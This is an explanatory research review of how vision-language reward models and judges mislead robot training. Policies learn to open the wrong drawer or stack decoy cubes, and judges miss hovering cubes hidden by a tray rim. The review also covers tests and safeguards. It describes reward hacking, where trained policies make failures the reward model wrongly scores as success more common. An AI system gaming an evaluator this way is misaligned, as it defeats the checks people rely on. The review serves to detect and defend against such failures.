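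Success rose by 10.0 points across all eight Robometer runs, but about half of that rise came from episodes in which the robot opened the middle drawer and also pulled the upper one further out. Successes without this side effect rose by only 4.8 points, compared with 10.8 points under the true completion reward.

Liang and colleagues used the published recipe in the table for their own robot. It subtracts one point per step, adds Robometer's estimate of progress, and ends the episode when the estimated probability of success exceeds .6. In a related set of drawer episodes, 89% of wrong-object failures passed this threshold, compared with only 73% of successes. The wrong-object failures also passed it earlier, at step 236 of 300 on average instead of step 295, so opening the wrong drawer reduced the total step penalty.

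Luo and colleagues used the threshold only to calculate the reward and let every episode run to its end. Their result therefore doesn't include any extra harm from stopping attempts early, which Liang and colleagues had observed with RoboReward.

The researchers repeated the Robometer experiment with another initial policy on a different drawer layout. This policy had already had some training with RoboReward and Robometer, so the results are harder to attribute to the new training alone. Training with Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8, while training with a completion reward raised success by 13.3 points and lowered wrong-object failures by 1.6.

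Training mostly taught the robot to open a drawer, without teaching it which one. When the same 512 starting conditions were compared before and after each of five runs, 302 episodes that had been other failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Changes between success and wrong-object failure nearly cancelled out, with 45 successes becoming wrong-object failures and 50 wrong-object failures becoming successes.

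### The same policies on a physical robot

The researchers also ran policies from the main experiment on a Franka Research 3 arm, with a real cabinet built to match the simulated one. None of the policies had been trained on the physical robot. For each reward, they tested three trained policies 40 times each, and they mixed these trials with 120 trials of the initial policy.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failure |
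|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The wrong-object rates of the two trained groups differ by 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from 4.2 to 25.0. The researchers had chosen this comparison before the first trial. Each of the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any of the three control policies.

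The evidence that success improved on the real robot is weaker. The Robometer policies succeeded 6.7 points more often than the initial policy, but the interval runs from −2.5 to 15.9. A test of this size could have missed the improvement while still detecting the new failure.

### Why the usual checks miss the problem

Before trusting a reward model, researchers commonly check that it separates successes from failures and that training a policy on it raises the success rate. The success rate did rise here, but it does not distinguish a robot that opens the wrong drawer from one that hardly moves.

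The usual measure of separation is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. A perfect reward model has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give .5. Robometer's AUROC was .850 on the initial policy's episodes. It was .539, with an interval that includes .5, when successes were compared only with wrong-object failures.

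Both figures can be true because the overall AUROC is a weighted average. Let S stand for successes, W for wrong-object failures, N for other failures and F for all failures. Then

A(S, F) = λ · A(S, W) + (1 − λ) · A(S, N), where λ = |W| / ( |W| + |N| ).

The initial policy produced 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, so λ, the wrong-object share of failures, is .17. Robometer separated successes from wrong-object failures with an AUROC of .539 and from the other failures with an AUROC of .914. Its overall AUROC was therefore .17 × .539 + .83 × .914 = .850. Even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the overall AUROC would still have been .76.

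Something similar happened with the other initial policy. Across all 20,992 episodes from that policy and the ones trained from it, the AUROC was .813 overall but only .372 between successes and wrong-object failures, meaning that a wrong-object failure usually scored higher than a success.

The exponential tilt explains why wrong-object failures became more common even in the main experiment, where they scored no higher than successes. Successes averaged .64 and wrong-object failures .61, both well above the mean of .32 for all episodes. Under weak optimization pressure, both should become more common as other failures become rarer.

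Luo and colleagues also reweighted the initial policy's 512 episodes until their average reward had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failure by 7.2 points. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 points for success and 10.2 for wrong-object failure. The method did not typically predict success this closely. With a different reward, it predicted that success would rise by 27.7 points, but the actual increase was 15.5.

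These results are compatible with the correlation Lee and colleagues found between accuracy and success. That correlation can't show how many of the remaining failures are harmless and how many involve another object.

### Changing the drawer in the instruction

The low AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures suggests that Robometer's scores depend little on which drawer the instruction names. To test this, the researchers had Robometer rescore the same frames from 3,584 recorded episodes under other instructions.

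| Instruction | Mean score of successes (middle drawer opened) | Mean score of wrong-object failures (upper drawer opened) |
|---|---|---|
| "open the middle drawer" | .68 | .62 |
| "open the top drawer" | .75 | .60 |
| "open the bottom drawer" | .76 | .64 |
| "pick up the cup" | .01 | .02 |

Changing "middle" to "top" in the instruction raised the scores in the left column and barely changed those in the right. If Robometer had scored the named drawer correctly, the left scores should have fallen and the right scores should have risen. An instruction about a cup brought every score close to zero. Robometer's score therefore depends on the kind of task, but it doesn't correctly reflect which drawer the instruction names.

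The upper drawer was already partly open, so pulling it out a little further may not have looked like opening it. This could help explain the right column, but not why opening the middle drawer scored higher when the instruction named a different drawer.

RoboReward 8B made the same error. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, it gave 4.91 out of 5 to episodes in which the robot opened the middle drawer and 4.83 to those in which the robot opened the top one.

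This is surprising at first because both models had trained on videos paired with the wrong instruction. In a test by Liang and colleagues, Robometer compared videos of two different tasks and 97.6% of the time chose the one that matched the instruction. But two tasks drawn from a large collection usually differ in the action or the kind of object, so a model can probably do well on this test without telling one drawer from another. Luo and colleagues recommend training on harder examples, in which the robot performs the same action on a different object in the same scene.

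The error may also come partly from the underlying VLM, since Robometer and RoboReward both build on Qwen3-VL. *TrustRoboReward* (2026), which proposes another reward model, describes a video of a robot told to put an onion into a pot. The robot moved an egg to the pot instead and left the onion on the table. The correct score was 1 out of 5, but the two sizes of RoboReward gave 4 and 5, and two Qwen3-VL models without reward training both gave 5. This is one selected example, and its objects differ in kind, while the drawers differ in position. Still, because RoboReward shares a base model with Robometer, it confirms the drawer result less independently than an unrelated model would.

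### Predictions made before training

The tilt explanation uses only the initial policy's episodes, so it should be able to predict which training runs will go wrong. Best-of-n selection confirmed the direction of a similar prediction for the language models that Shapira and colleagues studied. Luo and colleagues made their prediction before full reinforcement learning, on a different task.

In the new task, the robot has to place a bright red cube on a wooden block. A second cube, the decoy, is either nearly the same red or clearly blue. Stacking the decoy is a wrong-object failure. The initial policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which showed the decoy being stacked. It chose between the cubes mostly by position, so swapping them usually changed which one it stacked.

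Robometer's average scores for a finished stack also depended on where the cube had started:

| Cube stacked | From the upper position | From the lower position |
|---|---|---|
| Red target | .55 | .73 |
| Near-red decoy | .52 | .67 |

The target scored slightly higher than the decoy in either position, but position affected the score more than the choice of cube did. Stacking the decoy mainly replaces stacking the target, so we can predict what training will favour by comparing the two rewards within a scene. Training should favour the decoy when it is in the lower position, because stacking it earns .67 and stacking the target earns .55. With the cubes swapped, the target earns .73 and the decoy .52.

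In a less obvious case, the researchers kept the target in the upper position and trained with the near-red decoy in some episodes and the blue one in others. Robometer scored stacks of the blue cube very low, about .17 when the cube came from the lower position. The policy makes much the same choice of position whichever decoy is present, so they predicted that the low scores for blue would move the policy to the upper position with either decoy.

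| Target position | Decoy | Prediction for wrong-object stacks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | Near-red | Rise | 20% | 69% |
| Lower | Near-red | No rise | 18% | 0% |
| Upper | Near-red or blue | No rise | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions held. In the setting where training on Robometer raised the rate of wrong-object stacks to 69%, training on true success eliminated them. The difference in that rate between the two rewards was 68.8 percentage points, with an interval from 61.0 to 76.9. Robometer was a good reward in the other two settings, where success reached 88% and 84%.

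The two near-red settings used the same reward model and the same initial policy, but swapping two cubes turned a harmful reward into a useful one. A general accuracy score for Robometer could not have predicted this, because the result depended on which mistakes this policy could make instead of succeeding.

### When success itself falls

In a smaller version of the drawer experiment, training with Robometer lowered success. The researchers left the denoising network unchanged and trained only a *selector*, which picks one of 24 fixed noise sequences for the network to start from. Before training, the selector picked each sequence equally often. They trained it with PPO or with GRPO, another policy-gradient method, which compares each attempt with others in a small group.

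The table gives the number of successes and wrong-object failures in each run's test episodes. The last column gives results for the same kind of selector with a completion reward.

| Training run | Test episodes | Successes | Wrong-object failures | Successes with completion reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO 1 | 32 | 4 → 3 | 9 → 24 | 24 |
| PPO 2 | 32 | 11 → 2 | 4 → 28 | 19 |
| PPO 3 | 32 | 6 → 2 | 6 → 28 | 18 |
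| GRPO 1 | 64 | 12 → 4 | 8 → 54 | 54 |
| GRPO 2 | 64 | 10 → 4 | 14 → 53 | 58 |

Success fell by more than the statistical uncertainty in three of the five runs, and wrong-object failures rose by more than the uncertainty in all five. The completion reward led to many successes, so the available noise sequences were good enough for the task.

Robometer's average score rose by .31 to .49 in these runs, compared with .14 in the main experiment. The selector achieved this by concentrating on the highest-scoring sequences. On average it moved 2.07 nats from its starting point, which is about as concentrated as choosing evenly among three of the 24 sequences. Under such strong selection, the highest-scoring episodes matter most. With Robometer, 13 of the 16 highest-scoring episodes among the 20,992 mentioned earlier were wrong-object failures.

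Wrong-object failures clearly rose in 11 of the 20 selector runs, which covered both tasks and two reward models. LIV, which compares images with text much as CLIP does, caused a rise in all four stacking runs when the decoy was blue, but no clear rise in those runs when it was near-red, or in any of six drawer runs.

The tilt predicted the size of these changes quite well. With each decoy colour counted separately, and three cases left out because the calculation had no solution, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was .89 for wrong-object failures and .79 for success. However, Luo and colleagues set the strength of the tilt to match the reward gain each run had reached, so these weren't forecasts.

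### A check before training

The researchers turned their rule into a procedure for deciding whether to train on a reward:

1. Run the initial policy once on a set of test episodes.
2. Label each episode a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every episode with the proposed reward.
4. Compare the mean reward of the wrong-object failures with that of the episodes they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

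In these studies, the check took between 120 and 512 episodes, while a single training run took 5,040. A simulator can supply the labels. For a physical robot, a person can label these episodes from video, which is much less work than labelling everything the robot does during training.

The table shows the check's results in nine studies. The comparison column gives the mean reward over all episodes for the drawer task and over successful episodes for the stacking task. The last column gives the change in wrong-object failures under the learned reward minus the change under a true reward, in percentage points. The re-rendered reward is a repair that the next part of this section explains.

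| Study | Wrong-object mean | Comparison mean | Prediction | Difference from true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | .61 | .32 | Rise | +9.2 |
| Drawer, RoboReward 8B | .95 | .79 | Rise | +9.7 |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | .70 | .63 | Rise | +9.2 |
| Drawer, Robometer, other initial policy | .70 | .34 | Rise | +5.3 |
| Drawer, re-rendered reward | .19 | .27 | No rise | 0.0 |
| Stacking, target upper, near-red decoy | .67 | .55 | Rise | +68.8 |
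| Stacking, target lower, near-red decoy | .52 | .73 | No rise | 0.0 |
| Stacking, target upper, both decoys | .45 | .67 | No rise | 0.0 |
| Stacking, re-rendered reward | .01 | .55 | No rise | 0.0 |

The check predicted all nine results correctly, but the researchers made two of those predictions after training, both for the drawer with Robometer's ordinary success score. The results also overlap a good deal because they cover only two simulated tasks and three initial policies, each built for a single task. Most rewards had only three to eight training runs. It is unknown whether the check works as well for general-purpose robot policies, which may make a wider range of mistakes.

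Choosing the comparison group requires knowing something about the policy. If the researchers had compared wrong-object stacks with all episodes, as they did for the drawers, they would have predicted a rise in all three ordinary stacking studies and been wrong about two. They knew the two kinds of stack replaced each other because they had swapped the cubes and watched what the initial policy did. Anyone running the check on a new task would have to do something similar.

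The check also misses failures that nobody has named. Luo and colleagues mention an episode from earlier work in which a policy optimized against a learned reward pushed the upper drawer shut without opening the middle one. Their labels class this as an "other failure", a large group with mostly low scores, so a high score for it would barely change the group's average. The check can't score a failure that the initial policy never produces. And because it compares means, it can miss a reward that gives its highest scores to a few wrong-object failures.

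### Putting the other objects back

When the check predicts a problem, training more gently doesn't solve it. At every saved stage of training with Robometer, wrong-object failures had increased along with the distance from the initial policy, so stopping early only reduces them. Subtracting Robometer's score for "open the top drawer" from its score for "open the middle drawer" doesn't work either. Naming the wrong drawer in the instruction raises the score of a success, so the difference ranks successes below wrong-object failures about 80% of the time.

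One repair that worked was a small classifier that predicts success, trained for the drawer task on 384 episodes labelled by the simulator. Using it as the reward for the policy that had already had reward training raised success by 15.8 points and lowered wrong-object failures by 1.2 points. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score gave almost the same results, so Robometer added nothing measurable. But the classifier needs labelled examples for each new task, which general reward models are supposed to make unnecessary.

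The *re-rendered reward* doesn't need outcome labels. After an episode ends, a program restores the simulator's state at each of the eight frames. It then returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, leaves the robot and the named objects where they were in that frame, and renders new images. Robometer scores these images with the original instruction.

If the robot has opened only the upper drawer, the new images show the robot beside an unchanged cabinet. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from .61 to .19, close to the average for other failures, while successes still averaged .61. In stacking, the average score for wrong-object failures fell to .01.

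Training on this reward largely solved the problem. In the stacking setting where wrong-object failures had reached 69%, three runs ended with no such failures, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same changes as with the true completion reward. On the physical robot, the resulting policies succeeded about as often as the Robometer policies but opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2%.

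Two control experiments help explain the result. In one, the program re-rendered the images without moving any objects back. Wrong-object stacks then rose from 26 to between 47 and 91 out of 128, so the repair depends on returning the objects rather than on re-rendering the images. In the other, the researchers withheld the reward whenever an unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm. Training with this simpler rule reduced successes on the drawer task from 88 to 25 out of 512, because the initial policy had also nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes.

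The re-rendered reward ignores what happens to other objects, so a success that also pulls out the upper drawer earns as much as one that doesn't. With this reward, the share of episodes in which the upper drawer opened further rose by 4.7 points, about as much as with the completion reward.

The method also needs a list of the objects the instruction names, which is easy to make for "open the middle drawer". The list would be harder to make when the robot has to move something the instruction doesn't mention, such as a lid covering the requested object. Putting the lid back could then hide real progress from the reward model.

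The largest restriction is that training must happen in a simulator, because no program can restore a real scene to its earlier state and photograph it again with the other objects back in place. A policy trained in a simulator can still run on a physical robot afterwards, as it did in the Franka trials.

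## A gap under the cube that the camera cannot show

Training can make a policy's remaining failures harder for a VLM judge to recognise, even when the judge's answers are not used in training. Guan and colleagues found this in October 2026 with a simulated robot arm that puts a cube in a tray. If the gripper still holds the cube slightly above the tray floor, the rim hides the gap from a low camera, so the arm appears to have put the cube down.

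### Fewer failures, but a larger share missed

The cube is 4 cm wide, and the tray's rim is 2 cm above its floor. An attempt succeeds only if the cube rests on the tray floor and the gripper has let go. A *hover* is a failure in which the gripper still holds the cube more than 6 mm above the floor. The judge is Qwen3.8-27B, an open chat VLM. It receives one image of the final scene from a low camera in front of the tray and answers whether the robot has completed the instruction. The model, prompt, camera and threshold never change.

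The policy is a probability distribution over the settings of a scripted controller, such as how far the gripper descends and whether it opens. This is much simpler than a neural network. In each round, the arm makes 100 attempts with settings drawn from this distribution. A filter keeps some of the attempts, and a program refits the distribution to the settings of those it kept.

In the main experiment, the filter kept only attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes. One control never changed the initial distribution, and another refitted it to all 100 attempts regardless of outcome. The table shows averages over 20 random seeds, with 500 attempts per seed.

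| | No training | Refitting to all attempts | Training on true successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Hovers, per attempt | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Accepted hovers, per attempt | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| Share of hovers that the judge accepts | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Share of hovers below the rim | 31.3% | 45.7% | 52.6% |

The judge's record improves by one measure and worsens by another because

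misses per attempt = failures per attempt × misses per failure.

Without training, the arm produced 1,592 hovers in 10,000 attempts, and the judge accepted 497 of them. After training on true successes, the arm produced 175 hovers, and the judge accepted 86. Hovers fell by a factor of about nine, but the share that the judge missed rose from 31% to 49%, so misses per attempt fell by a factor of almost six. Training therefore reduced undetected failures but made the judge less reliable at raising an alarm when the arm hovers.

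Hover height explains nearly all of the change. Without training, the judge accepted 431 of 499 hovers below the rim but only 66 of 1,093 at or above it. After training, it accepted 82 of 91 below the rim and 4 of 84 at or above it. If the acceptance rate for each group had stayed the same, the larger share of low hovers would have raised the overall rate from 31% to 48%, close to the 49% in the pooled counts. Guan and colleagues call this *coverage shift*, meaning that learning changes which failures reach the judge while the judge stays the same.

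The increase of 18.9 percentage points has a wide 95% interval (9.7 to 28.1) because training left only 4 to 15 hovers per seed. It also comes from a single combination of judge, task and camera, and the researchers revised the experiment after seeing earlier results.

Refitting alone accounts for 10.3 of the 18.9 points, although it didn't improve the success rate. The initial policy sampled heights uniformly between 4 and 50 mm, but the refitted policy uses a log-normal distribution, which puts more weight on low heights. The researchers calculate that this change raises the share of target heights below 20 mm from 35% to 41%. Repeated refitting lowered the average height further. Selecting true successes added the remaining 8.6 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 15.8.

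The controller's design may also explain this remainder. The program caps the probability of opening the gripper at 98%, and training on true successes reached that cap in every round after the first. The arm therefore kept holding the cube in about 2% of its attempts at the tray, close to the 1.8% of attempts that ended in a hover. Attempts with and without a release draw their heights from the same distribution, so a policy that learns to release the cube lower also hovers lower.

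Guan and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but haven't tested it by removing the cap or separating the two heights. A neural network might not link the two heights in this way. In a small pilot with a diffusion policy that stacked cubes, only 3 of 500 attempts ended in a hover, too few to show whether the effect carries over.

### Why this is not reward hacking

The camera angle hid the distance that mattered, as in the 2017 grasping example, but here the policy could not gain from the judge's errors because the judge's verdicts did not affect its training. The simulator rejected every hover, so training never reinforced one.

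The experiment matters as a control because the same rise in misses could easily be mistaken for exploitation. In an earlier run of the same task, the researchers also trained a policy on the attempts that the judge accepted. The judge then accepted 48% of that policy's hovers, up from 31% without training, but it also accepted 49% of the hovers from a policy trained on true successes. Without that comparison, someone might have concluded that the first policy had learned to fool the judge.

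The policy trained on the judge's verdicts hovered 469 times in 10,000 attempts, compared with 176 for the policy trained on true successes. The judge's errors left more failures in place but did not make the average failure harder to detect. By contrast, the wrong-object failures that Luo and colleagues counted became more common only under the learned reward.

Text verifiers can also appear to get worse as a policy improves. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a verifier that rejects 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong one's.

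Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, show that this can happen to the measured accuracy of a perfect checker. Suppose that an answer must be correct and also have the right format, and that the checker scores only the format. Let q be the share of failed answers whose format is right. The checker scores every success above the badly formatted failures but ties on the others, so its AUROC for overall success is

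(1 − q) · 1 + q · ½ = 1 − q/2.

On a set of school mathematics problems, training raised q from .16 to .96. This lowered the AUROC of a perfect format checker from .92 to .52, barely above chance, because the policy had almost stopped making the errors that the checker detects. Retraining the checker on the policy's latest answers could then seriously degrade it, since those answers contain almost no formatting errors to learn from. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend keeping the old failures in both the test and the training data.

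The tray differs in that the judge is supposed to reject every hover, so its higher miss rate is a real weakness. The remedy is similar, though, because a fixed set of hovers at many heights would have revealed the weakness before training began.

### Just below the rim

The researchers' first set of test images lacked such hovers. In its low-camera images, all the hovers were above the rim and the judge accepted no failures, so the researchers classified this setting as having no blind spot. When they later trained on the judge's verdicts, hovers made up 81% of the failures it accepted.

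They then made a direct comparison in 40 scenes. In each scene the arm held the cube at four positions below the rim and four above it. The judge accepted 148 of the 160 hovers below the rim and none of the 160 above. The result depended heavily on the camera:

| Camera | Accepted below the rim (of 160) | Accepted above the rim (of 160) |
|---|---|---|
| Low, in front | 148 | 0 |
| Oblique | 160 | 85 |
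| Level, from the side | 16 | 0 |
| Directly above | 0 | 0 |

A judge can accept a failure because the image lacks the evidence or because the judge misreads evidence that is there. Both may have happened with the low camera. A rough calculation from the published camera position suggests that, for a centred cube, the near wall hides everything up to about 1.3 cm above the tray floor, so a cube held 1 cm up would show no gap. A cube held between 1.5 and 2 cm up should show a thin strip of empty space, yet the judge accepted 67 of 77 such hovers.

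The gripper's fingers are another clue besides the gap. The top of the cube stays well above the rim, so the fingers around it should be visible. But a single still image may not show whether they are gripping the cube or have just let go.

### Nine judges and four cameras

Guan and colleagues rendered each of 348 final states from all four cameras, for 1,392 images in total, to separate the effect of the camera from that of the outcome. Some images showed the tray task, and others showed a red cube that the arm was supposed to stack on a green one. The nine judges were Qwen3.8-27B, the older and smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, RoboReward 8B, five commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and a small classifier built on DINOv2 features. The comparison isn't quite even, because RoboReward received short clips, the classifier used only the oblique camera, and Claude Opus 5.5 used only two cameras.

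Judges repeatedly made two kinds of error, accepting hovers mostly from the oblique camera and cubes lying on the table behind the goal mostly from the low front camera. From the oblique camera, for example, Qwen3.8 accepted 17 of 32 hovers above the green cube and Qwen3-VL accepted 19.

The researchers decided in advance which images contained visible evidence of failure. They judged that the oblique camera shows when a cube is hovering, so they classified accepting one as a misreading. They did not expect the low camera to reveal that a cube lay behind the tray, and Qwen3-VL accepted all 17 such failures. But Qwen3.8 rejected all 17 from the same images while accepting all 51 successes, so the images must have contained enough evidence that Qwen3-VL failed to use.

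Missing evidence doesn't always cause a false positive. The researchers classified hovers seen from directly above, where the robot's hand often covers the cube, as not visibly wrong. Qwen3.8 still rejected all 320 hovers from that camera in the 40 scenes. A judge can avoid false positives by answering "no" when it can't confirm success, though it may then reject real successes too.

A judge can also notice a clue and disregard it. The researchers asked each judge separately whether the gripper was holding the cube, along with three other questions, and used a regression to measure how strongly each answer predicted its verdict. A negative weight on the grasp answer means that the judge tends to reject attempts in which it reports a grasp. For an ideal observer of the stacking images, the weight would be −.86. It was −.02 for GPT-6 Astra, .09 for Claude Fable 5.1 and .10 for Gemini 3.6 Flash.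 Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did somewhat better, at −.32 and −.41. Some judges reported a grasp and accepted the attempt anyway, although the regression doesn't show how they reached their verdicts.

*FailBench* has a plainer case of misreading, recorded on a real robot. The arm dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl was empty in every later frame. Gemma-4-31B, an open VLM, judged the attempt successful and wrote in its reasoning that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl.

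A reward model can be more accurate overall and still have a more concentrated blind spot. Qwen3.8 accepted about 10% of the failures in the diagnostic images, compared with 21% for Qwen3-VL. But in a larger sample from the initial policy, hovers seen from the oblique camera made up 62% of the failures that Qwen3.8 accepted and 28% of those that Qwen3-VL accepted.

Guan and colleagues expected these error rates to predict which failures a judge would accept later. For attempts from the initial policy, the forecasts met their criterion for five of eight judges, but in a later analysis they did not clearly beat both simpler methods for any judge. For policies in training, the forecasts did worse than assuming that the judge accepts every type of failure equally often. Much of the problem came from the tray with the low camera, where the missing low hovers had led to a forecast of no accepted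 failures.

### When the judge selects the training data

A separate set of experiments used the judge to select which attempts the policy learned from. These experiments covered eight settings, combining two judges, two tasks and two cameras.

Errors that follow a pattern can do more harm than random ones in text too. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic with a checker that made controlled mistakes. Random errors mostly slowed learning, but when the checker accepted every answer containing the word "python", the models' accuracy fell almost to zero.

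To test whether the pattern of errors mattered for the robot, Guan and colleagues used a *permutation control*. In each round, the judge labels all 100 attempts. A program then shuffles the judge's acceptances among the true successes and, separately, among the true failures. Suppose the judge accepts 6 of 20 failures, all with the cube behind the tray. After shuffling, 6 of the 20 failures are still accepted, but they are a random selection. The shuffle keeps the number of errors the same and removes only their link to what the arm did.

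The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the final policies produced the failures that the judge was prone to accept. An *edge* failure leaves the cube close to the goal but not properly in place. For Qwen3.8 with the tray and the low camera, where the researchers had found no blind spot, they counted hovers.

| Judge, task and camera | Failure | Judge's verdicts | Shuffled verdicts | Difference (95% interval) |
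|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, tray, low | Behind | 15.4 | 1.2 | 14.2 (6.0 to 21.4) |
| Qwen3.8, tray, oblique | Edge, hover | 16.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 (4.6 to 7.8) |
| Qwen3.8, stack, oblique | Hover | 5.6 | 2.0 | 3.6 (1.6 to 5.6) |
| Qwen3-VL, stack, oblique | Hover | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 (0.8 to 5.8) |
| Qwen3-VL, stack, low | Behind, hover | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 (−1.4 to 5.4) |
| Qwen3-VL, tray, oblique | Edge, hover | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.6 (−0.2 to 1.4) |
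| Qwen3.8, stack, low | Behind | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 (0.0 to 0.6) |
| Qwen3.8, tray, low | Hover | 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.2 (−3.2 to 3.2) |

The pattern of errors clearly mattered in four settings, but it is unclear whether it mattered in the other four. In the setting with the largest difference, policies trained on the judge's own verdicts succeeded in 75.8% of attempts, compared with 92.8% for those trained on the shuffled verdicts. The effect varied even in that setting. Of the five policies trained on the judge's own verdicts, one never left the cube behind the tray, while another left it there in 31 of 100 attempts. The control is also imperfect because the two versions produce different attempts after the first round, so the judge may make more errors on one version than on the other.

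Most of these results are not reward hacking. In an earlier version of the experiment, training on the judge's verdicts made the relevant failures less common in six of the seven settings with a known blind spot. It usually removed fewer failures than training on true successes did, so the judge's errors mainly slowed the improvement.

The exception was Qwen3-VL with the tray and the low camera, where failures with the cube behind the tray rose by 7.8 points. Success also rose, from roughly two thirds to three quarters of attempts. This judge had accepted every success and every cube behind the tray in the diagnostic images, so its acceptance rate very likely rose too. This setting therefore probably meets the wider definition of reward hacking, as a specific failure became more common along with success.

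The researchers also tried to predict how common these failures would be after training. Keeping only accepted attempts changes the balance in a simple way:

new ratio of failures to successes = old ratio × (share of failures accepted / share of successes accepted).

In the oblique camera's diagnostic images of the tray, Qwen3.8 accepted edge and hover failures 45% as often as successes. If that held in every round, the ratio of these failures to successes would fall to less than 1% of its starting value after six rounds. Only 0.3% of final attempts were therefore expected to fail in these ways, but 16.0% did.

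The forecast failed mainly because the acceptance rates changed between rounds. On the policy's own attempts, Qwen3.8 accepted these failures 82% as often as successes in the first round and 97% as often in the fifth, when filtering barely reduced the share of failures. Refitting also changes the policy in ways the formula leaves out, as the control without selection had already shown.

### A stricter threshold, a second view and a grasp check

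Guan and colleagues tested three safeguards for training on a judge's verdicts. The first raises the score an attempt needs until the judge accepts at most 5% of its most troublesome kind of failure in the diagnostic images. The second has the judge re-evaluate every accepted attempt from another camera. The third, a grasp check, uses the same judge to determine whether the gripper is holding the cube and rejects the attempt if the output is "yes". The table gives the final success rate in percent. Training on true successes reached 97.0%.

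| Judge, task and camera | Judge alone | Stricter threshold | Second view | Grasp check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, stack, oblique | 85.6 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 96.8 |
| Qwen3.8, stack, oblique | 87.0 | 97.6 | 97.4 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3.8, tray, oblique | 84.6 | 95.4 | 95.6 | 91.6 |
| Qwen3-VL, tray, low | 75.6 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-VL, tray, oblique | 96.4 | 97.8 | 97.4 | 96.4 |
| Qwen3.8, stack, low | 95.2 | 97.8 | 94.8 | 97.2 |
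| Qwen3-VL, stack, low | 91.4 | 72.8 | 93.8 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3.8, tray, low | 95.6 | 94.6 | 97.4 | 97.2 |

A stricter threshold works when the judge gives successes clearly higher scores than failures, as in the first three settings. When Qwen3-VL judged stacking from the low camera, the threshold had to be so high that the judge accepted only about a third of the successes in the diagnostic images. The policy then had too few good examples and ended up far worse than with no safeguard. The grasp check was similarly harmful in this setting, presumably because the judge detected grasps that weren't there.

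The second view was the most dependable safeguard, with at least 93.8% success everywhere. Its benefit didn't come only from accepting fewer attempts. With Qwen3-VL, the tray and the low camera, the researchers also trained a policy on the same number of attempts as the second view had accepted, but picked the ones the judge scored highest from the first camera. That policy reached 81.2%, compared with 94.0% with the second view. Adding more judges for the same recording seems to help less. In *FailBench*, a majority vote of the three best judges scored .78, barely above the best single judge's .76.

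Even so, the researchers' rule for choosing a safeguard failed. They had predicted that a second view would beat a stricter threshold wherever the judge's scores didn't separate success from failure, but the second view was ahead in only one of those three settings, by 4.8 points, with an interval that includes zero. The second view also had advantages that a physical robot might lack. The simulator could freely render it from any position, and the researchers chose the camera for each setting using images whose true outcomes they knew.
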